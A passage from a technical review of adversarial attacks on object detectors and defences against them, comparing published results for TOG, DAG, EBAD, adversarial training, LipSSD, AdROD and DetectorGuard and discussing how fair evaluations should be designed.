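The perturbations were not too small either. The survey's distortion figure for full-loss TOG on YOLOv3 corresponds to a typical change of about 6.3 brightness levels per pixel, out of a permitted 10. But uniform random noise within the same limit would produce a typical change of about 5.8, so the size of the change can't be used to judge how well the attack had optimised its pattern.

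Image size is a more promising explanation. In Chow's tests, slightly shrinking the attacked images restored about 30% of YOLOv3's mAP. If the survey's software saved the attacked images and resized them again before testing, the attacks could have lost a similar share of their effect, though nobody has checked this.

The rewritten code may also be the cause. Nguyen and colleagues converted TOG from one software framework to another, following the paper's description as best they could, and warn that their results may differ from the originals. An error in how the new code builds the loss could weaken one version of the attack more than another.

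The survey's figures for TOG on YOLOv3 are probably the outlier. In a different group's tests for RAD, ten-step attacks also nearly eliminated YOLOv3's accuracy, although with a larger budget. The survey's figures are better read as a lower bound on the attack's effect than as a measure of YOLOv3's resistance to it.

### Four attacks on one Faster R-CNN

Chow and colleagues tested the same Faster R-CNN against four attacks that target different components. Full-loss TOG lowered mAP the most, followed by DAG and R-AP, and all three brought it below 5%. UEA, which attacks features as well as class scores, lowered it only to 18.07%.

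Resizing put UEA at a disadvantage, so its last place isn't good evidence that attacking features is less effective than attacking other components. UEA's generator produces images of 300 × 300 pixels, which the team had to enlarge to 600 × 600 for this detector. On the images at their original size, the detector's mAP was 3.86%, which puts UEA between DAG and R-AP.

All four attacks thus leave the detector with less than 5%, and the remaining differences are too small to rank the attacks. TOG's perturbations were about 30 times as large overall as DAG's, and UEA's were nearly 100 times as large. TOG took ten steps, DAG and R-AP took more than 30, and UEA took a single pass through its generator. DAG's result is the most impressive for showing which component fails under the smallest perturbation, but nobody tested the other three attacks with a budget that small.

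### EBAD and the balance between losses

EBAD is the attack that the survey uses to compare a wider range of detectors. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, describe it as a search for one perturbation that lowers the training losses of several surrogates together, with a false label for one object as the desired output. The losses differ greatly in size. On these mislabelling targets, YOLOv3's was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so a plain sum mostly follows YOLOv3. EBAD corrects this by giving surrogate $i$ the weight

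$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j} L_j}{N L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is its loss and $N$ is the number of surrogates. With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and both surrogates then contribute 30.5 to the sum. At a budget of 10/255, balancing raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 27.9% to 71.1%, and lowered it on YOLOv3 only from 91.5% to 85.7%. EBAD can then adjust the weights further after a few queries to the target.

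The same imbalance can arise between the terms of one detector's loss, as in R-AP, where the box offsets outweigh the scores. An attack on the "full loss" may mostly target one component and have little effect on the others, so its success does not show that attacking all components at once is best.

### Robustness with and without access

The survey ran EBAD on 500 COCO images for every pairing of seven detectors, using one as the surrogate and one as the target. When the two are the same, the attack is white-box. The table gives the drop in mAP, in per cent, for each pairing and for random noise of the same maximum size, which the survey measured separately on all 5,000 images. FCOS is a one-stage detector without anchors, and GLIP takes text prompts.

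| Target | Backbone | Random noise | Mean of six other surrogates | Strongest of the six | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 9.96 | 13.99 | 17.44 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 2.84 | 5.10 | 6.22 | 22.83 |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNet | 2.41 | 4.41 | 7.58 | 43.38 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 5.78 | 11.10 | 19.05 | 27.40 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 4.41 | 6.62 | 7.72 | 18.27 |
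| DETR | ResNet-50 | 5.54 | 7.85 | 8.81 | 8.01 |
| GLIP | Swin-T | 3.26 | 4.58 | 5.31 | 14.85 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attacks and robustness to black-box attacks are unrelated, though seven detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The clearest example is YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone, which loses the most when the attacker has its gradients and the least when the attacker uses those of a surrogate detector. This makes sense because a black-box result depends on how closely the surrogates resemble the target, and no other detector here has a MobileNet backbone.

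The black-box column follows the noise column much more closely. The detectors rank in almost the same order in both, and random noise alone accounts for between half and three quarters of each mean black-box drop. Differences between detectors in the black-box column may therefore reflect how well they handle noisy images more than how well they resist an attack.

Sharing a backbone only sometimes helped attacks transfer. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS all use ResNet-50, but adversarial images made on Faster R-CNN reduced RetinaNet's mAP by 19.05% and FCOS's by only 6.57%. Transfer from Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet was much stronger in the tests on driving photographs. The attack in those tests was stronger and nearly eliminated its own surrogate's accuracy, whereas an attack that barely harms its surrogate has little effect on other detectors.

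### What DETR's small loss means

DETR lost only 8.01% in the white-box test, the smallest white-box drop in the table. The survey counts this as a sign that stronger detectors also tend to be more robust, but two other results in the same row suggest that the attack failed. DETR lost 5.54% to random noise alone, and it lost more to images made on RetinaNet (8.81%) than to the attack that used its own gradients. A white-box attacker could also have used the RetinaNet images, so the attack missed stronger perturbations that were available.

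The survey's transfer test gave a similar result. It attacked several surrogates together, with weights adjusted for RetinaNet as the target, and tested the resulting images on 26 detectors. Images from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 lowered DETR's mAP by 16.61%, and images from four surrogates lowered it by 25.47%. Detectors trained with text lost less with the four surrogates, at 6.33% for the largest GLIP model and 6.06% for the larger of two Grounding DINO models. However, all four surrogates were older designs, so the test covers only transfer from older detectors, not attacks designed for the newer ones.

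EBAD also has a different aim from most of the attacks researchers compare it with, because it tries to relabel only one object in each image. In an image of seven objects, a fully successful attack leaves the other six unchanged, so mAP falls only slightly. The EBAD paper instead measures how often the chosen object is relabeled, which happened in 29.0% of PASCAL VOC images when DETR was the black-box target. Relabeling a stop sign could matter a great deal to a driver but barely change mAP over thousands of objects. Jayasundara and colleagues nevertheless list EBAD, at 34.9% mAP on DETR, as weaker than their own attack, which tries to ruin every detection.

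That attack, on the encoder's attention, almost eliminated DETR's detections with a smaller budget of 8/255. In general, if $m_a$ is a detector's mAP under attack $a$, its mAP under the worst perturbation within the budget satisfies

$$m_{\text{worst}} \le \min_a m_a$$

DETR's small loss under EBAD shows only that this attack, with these settings, did not find a damaging perturbation. It is not evidence that DETR would withstand a stronger attack.

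DETR's later collapse does not show that attention is the weak component either, because the AFOG attack on class and box outputs also left it with very little accuracy at the same perturbation limit of 8/255. The main difference from the survey is that the attackers in the later tests set out to destroy accuracy and used DETR's gradients to do it.

### What a fair test would hold constant

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliable comparisons of attacks to mismatched models, unverified code and uneven computing budgets. All three problems occur in the tests above. A comparison of components would need one detector with fixed weights, one set of images and one way of resizing them. It should also count gradient calculations instead of queries, because a query count would miss extra work an attack does between queries.

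Only the loss should then change. On YOLOv3, researchers could try to hide the same people by lowering objectness alone, class scores alone or the product of the two. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé came close to this on YOLOv2 when they tested three patches with the same purpose, and the patch targeting objectness was clearly the most effective. But each loss needs its best formulation, because a poor one can make a vulnerable component look robust. The attacks on DETR's attention, for example, were far weaker when they targeted the attention weights instead of the raw scores. The step size and the number of steps also need tuning for each loss, since the ranking in the survey changed between one step and ten.

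Each comparison should count the objects that the detector still found, mislabelled, boxed in the wrong place or missed, along with any false boxes. These counts require a score threshold chosen in advance. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses 0.5 for ordinary detectors and 0.3 for those that take text prompts, because users normally run them at different settings. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that, for patches, the average precision of the attacked object reflects how well a defence works, which supports measuring the target instead of the whole scene.

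Comparing attacks on different components requires more than one perturbation budget, because at 8/255 most attacks on undefended detectors leave so little accuracy that the components look equally vulnerable. It would be more informative to report the smallest budget at which attacking each component's loss makes the detector miss half the objects, with random noise of the same size as a control.

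Even a test under the same conditions would compare attack losses rather than the components themselves, because a perturbation can disturb several components at once. To find out which disturbance matters, researchers would have to swap one component's output at a time between the clean and the attacked image. To learn whether having a component makes a detector more vulnerable to attack, they would have to train the same detector with and without it. Objectness would be the easiest component to start with, since YOLO models exist both with and without it.

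## Whether defending one component protects the others

If an attack on one component damages others through the features they share, defending one might also protect the others through those features. Researchers can check this by training a detector to resist attacks on one loss and then attacking it through a different loss.

### Training on one loss, attacking another

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang examined how a detector's classification and localisation losses affect each other. On an ordinary SSD, a one-step attack on the classification loss also made the boxes fit worse, and an attack on the localisation loss also lowered classification accuracy. The shared backbone can explain both effects, but duplicate removal cannot, because Zhang and Wang measured them before NMS removed duplicate boxes.

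However, the gradients of the classification and localisation losses often point in different directions. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the classification loss by 3 and lowers the localisation loss by 1. An attack that maximises their sum brightens the pixel, which slightly improves the box.

Zhang and Wang therefore attacked each loss separately during adversarial training. For each training image, they made one adversarial copy per loss and trained the detector on the copy with the larger total loss. They compared this with training on attacks against one loss alone and against the sum of the losses. The table gives mAP in per cent at IoU 0.5 on PASCAL VOC, with an attack budget of 8/255.

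| Training | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Class loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| More damaging copy | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Training on attacks against either the class loss or the box loss protected against both. The detector trained only on class-loss attacks resisted the box-loss attack better than the detector trained on that attack, and the box-trained detector likewise did better against the class-loss attack. This would be expected if most of the protection lies in the shared features. The DAG column shows an exception, since training on boxes alone left the detector much more exposed to this attack on class scores. The R-AP column doesn't measure protection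 of region proposals, because SSD has none. All the defenses reduced accuracy on clean images, and even the best method lost a third of it.

Later results have largely superseded these figures. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, retested the method with 20 smaller attack steps. An SSD trained on the more damaging copy kept 19.6% under the class-loss attack and 38.1% under the box-loss attack, compared with 20.7% and 37.7% for one trained on the sum of the two losses. The advantage of separating the losses disappeared. They did not repeat the training on a single loss, so the crossover in the table still comes from only one experiment.

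AARD, a defence that tries to tell attacked images from clean ones, fared far worse in the same retest. Its reported mAP under a class-loss attack was 41.5%, but this fell to 0.7% when Li and colleagues changed only the attack's step size.

### Is a robust backbone enough?

Most detectors start from a backbone that has learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a very large collection. Earlier defences used a backbone trained on clean photographs and introduced attacked images only when training the detector. Li and colleagues instead started from a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, but changed the backbone's weights more slowly than the rest.

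These results are for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, measured as mAP in per cent at IoU 0.5, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. All four detectors were trained on attacked images.

| Starting backbone | Backbone's learning rate | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 | 39.1 |
| Robust | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 |
| Robust | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
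| Robust | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 | 49.9 |

The closest evidence comes from the frozen backbone, which gave nearly all of the benefit against both losses even though it had never been trained on attacks against a detector. Training it at the full rate removed most of that benefit, at least with this optimiser. However, the later parts of the detector were trained on attacked images in every case, so the results show that the backbone matters a great deal, but not whether a robust backbone is enough on its own.

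In a smaller experiment on an image classifier, Li and colleagues defended only one part of the network. They trained either the early or the late half of a ResNet-50 on attacked images and froze the other half. Accuracy under attack was 38.56% when the early half was defended and 9.88% when the late half was. They suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so later layers have trouble correcting its effects.

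The choice of head mattered less than the backbone. The team compared Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a DETR variant that trains faster, on COCO with an attack budget of 4/255. With the same robust ResNet-50 backbone, all three scored between 25% and 28% under the class-loss attack. Switching to a robust ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional backbone, raised them all to about 32%. Part of that gain is ordinary accuracy, since the ConvNeXt versions also scored 3 to 7 points higher on clean images.

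Not every output was protected equally, though. Starting DN-DETR from a robust ResNet-50 instead of an ordinary one raised mAP from 18.4% to 27.7% under the class-loss attack, but only from 43.6% to 43.8% under the box-loss attack.

All these tests used faint changes to the whole image to attack class scores, boxes or both. None separately attacked region proposals, DN-DETR's attention or NMS, and none used patches. The missing attention test matters because a patch in the corner of an image can disrupt DETR by drawing attention to one token, and a backbone that resists faint noise may do little to stop that.

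### LipSSD: limiting how fast the outputs can change

Adversarial training teaches a detector to resist the attacks it has seen. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, built the resistance into the network's layers instead. A function $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ if, for every change $\delta$ to its input,

$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

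The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change could together enlarge it 1,024 times. LipSSD holds nearly every layer of SSD's backbone, extra feature layers and class head to a constant of 1, so those layers cannot enlarge a change. One pooling layer has a constant of 3. The box head has no limit, because it is unclear how well layers with limited constants can learn to predict coordinates. The score threshold and NMS are unchanged. A variant, SLipSSD, allows larger constants to improve accuracy.

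The table gives mAP in per cent at IoU 0.5 on PASCAL VOC. None of the three detectors trained on attacked images.

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| Class loss | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| Box loss | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG, fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG, vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG, mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

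The budget here limits the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation to 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 image, that changes each pixel value by about 1.5 brightness levels, less than a fifth of the 8 levels that a limit of 8/255 allows. The figures are therefore not comparable with Zhang and Wang's.

The unconstrained box head was not LipSSD's weakest point on these images, since the detector kept twice as much mAP under the box-loss attack as under the class-loss attack. However, an IoU threshold of 0.5 still counts slightly shifted boxes as correct, and the paper reports no stricter threshold. LipFCOS, which applies the same idea to FCOS and also leaves the final box layer unconstrained, showed the opposite pattern on LARD, a collection of simulated runway images. It kept 67.1% under the class-loss attack but only 37.4% under the box-loss attack. The unconstrained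 layer may be the cause, but ordinary FCOS was also weaker against the box-loss attack on LARD, and a small shift is enough to spoil the box around a tiny runway.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the images. On the KITTI driving photographs, LipSSD scored 76.8% without an attack, compared with 79.8% for SSD. Under the class-loss attack, LipSSD kept 65.3% and SSD kept 22.9%. But the attack's budget was only 1 on images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, or about a seventh of a brightness level per value. The KITTI results therefore show that the constraint can be applied with little loss of clean accuracy, but they provide little evidence about resistance to attacks of the usual size.

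Two further experiments suggest that the protection comes largely from the features. In one, Lébé and colleagues varied a constant that multiplies the class scores in the training loss. The constant is not part of the box loss, but changing it also changed how well SLipSSD resisted the box-loss attack. In the other, they trained SSD and SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial method and raised the budget to 5. SSD did slightly better against the two losses used in training, but SLipSSD did better against the other four attacks. Its advantage was largest against mislabelling, where it kept 53.7% and SSD kept 38.4%. The constrained layers evidently made up for some of the weaknesses left by training against only two losses.

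The tests did not cover patches or attacks that slow the detector or target its region proposals or attention. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is still an open problem, so the method does not yet extend to DETR. A square patch 50 pixels wide that shifts every value by half the range has a Euclidean norm of about 43, far above the budgets of 3 and 5.

### Alternating patches and training

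Bayer and colleagues' rounds of patches and retraining on YOLOv10 also test whether adversarial training can keep up with patches. In training, each person had only a 25% chance of carrying a patch, because a detector trained with patches on too many people might learn to treat a patch as a sign of a person.

Training on only the three newest patches made the detector less resistant to the previous round's patches. Training on all the patches so far corrected this, but average precision under new patches did not fully recover to its level with plain grey squares. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not a sufficient defence.

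All the patches attacked the "person" scores, so the defence fell short on the same component it was trained to protect. The experiment did not test attacks on box positions or attacks that create false objects.

A mismatch in patch size may explain some of the failure. The training patches were 75% to 90% as wide as the shorter side of a person's box, while the test patches were 50% as wide. Bayer and colleagues warn that other settings could change the results.

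### AdROD: changing the network for every frame

*AdROD* describes a defence that trains only on clean images and tries to avoid giving the attacker a fixed model to target. For each video frame, it uses a HyperNetwork, a network that turns random numbers into weights for another network, to generate ten variants of YOLOv5s. The variants have different weights in the backbone and neck, and each receives its own version of the image, with the pixels shuffled within 4 × 4 blocks. A patch that hides an object from one variant should then fail on some of the others.

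If the variants give very different objectness scores at the same place, the continuous version, AdROD-I, treats this as a sign of a hidden object and may keep a low-confidence box there. It then merges the result with the original detector's output.

The table compares AdROD-I with adversarial training on patched stop signs. It shows the percentage of images in which the attack succeeded, for one type of patch per object.

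| Patched object | No defence | Training on patched stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Person | 68.5 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Traffic light | 72.9 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |

Training on stop signs hardly protected the detection of people, although every class uses the same backbone. AdROD-I protected all four objects and lowered clean mAP at IoU 0.5 only slightly, from 56.2% to 54.1%.

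These success rates do not show which output the defence restored, because they combine three kinds of error: missing the object, giving it the wrong class and placing its box badly. All the patches were designed to hide objects by lowering confidence scores, so the defence was not tested against attacks designed to change labels or shift boxes. The paper explicitly excludes fabricated objects.

AdROD-I's merging rule gives some reason to doubt that the protection would extend that far. When a box from the original detector and one from the variants overlap well and have the same class, AdROD-I keeps the original's box, even if an attack has shifted it slightly. It keeps both boxes when they overlap little, so a false object that only the original detector detects would remain in the output.

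The paper also tests attackers who know the defence but not its random numbers. Their best patch succeeded against the stop-sign defence in 25.7% of cases. A patch optimised against ten generated variants instead of two succeeded in 15.3%, but it also worked on only 22.2% of images with no defence. The optimisation had largely failed, so a better-optimised patch might succeed more often against the defence.

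Running ten variants is slow, at 5.4 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier. AdROD-II starts them only when a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames, so it processes 68.7 frames per second normally and 13.9 on average under attack. An attacker might hide an object just to slow the system down, but the tests did not examine this. Defences against slowdown address a separate problem.

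### DetectorGuard: checking objectness with a second model

The defences described so far change the detector. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) leaves it unchanged and adds a second network to check for objects the detector has missed. This network estimates objectness across the image. If it finds a cluster of high objectness where the detector reports no box, the system raises an alert. If only the detector finds an object, the system accepts the detection, so the second network's misses do no harm on clean images.

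Each objectness estimate draws on small windows of the image, 33 pixels wide, and a small patch can reach only a few of them. For a patch of width $p$ and windows of width $r$ spaced $s$ pixels apart, the number of windows affected along each side is at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

With windows spaced 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 64 (8 × 8) of the 2,304 windows in a 416 × 416 image. The network also sets negative class scores to zero, so a patch meant to hide an object can't push the affected scores below zero.

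This allows a guarantee. For each object that the detector finds in the clean image, Xiang and Mittal calculate what would remain if a patch erased every score it could reach, and repeat this for every permitted position. If a large enough cluster always remains, the object is certified. No single patch of that size can then hide it without raising an alert, even if the attacker knows the whole system. These are the shares of objects certified with YOLOv4 as the detector, in per cent:

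| Photographs | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
| COCO | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| KITTI | 30.6 | 10.9 | 2.1 |

The figures are minimums because the defense may still work against many attacks on objects without a certificate. They are lowest for a patch on the object itself, the usual arrangement in attacks on people and stop signs. On clean PASCAL VOC images, the defense lowered average precision only slightly, from 92.9% to 92.4%, and gave false alerts on 4% of images when the detector found 80% of the objects.

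For certified objects, the guarantee holds whether the patch attacks the main detector's class scores, proposals or features, because the second network does not use the detector's backbone. But it covers only attacks that hide objects, not those that create false ones, and it does not cover multiple patches. The guarantee is met if a box touches part of the object, much as in the PASR measure, even if the label is wrong. A faint perturbation of the whole image would reach every window, so nothing could be certified. The limit on the scores stops a patch from pushing them below zero, but a patch may still be able to raise them on an empty road and set off an alert.
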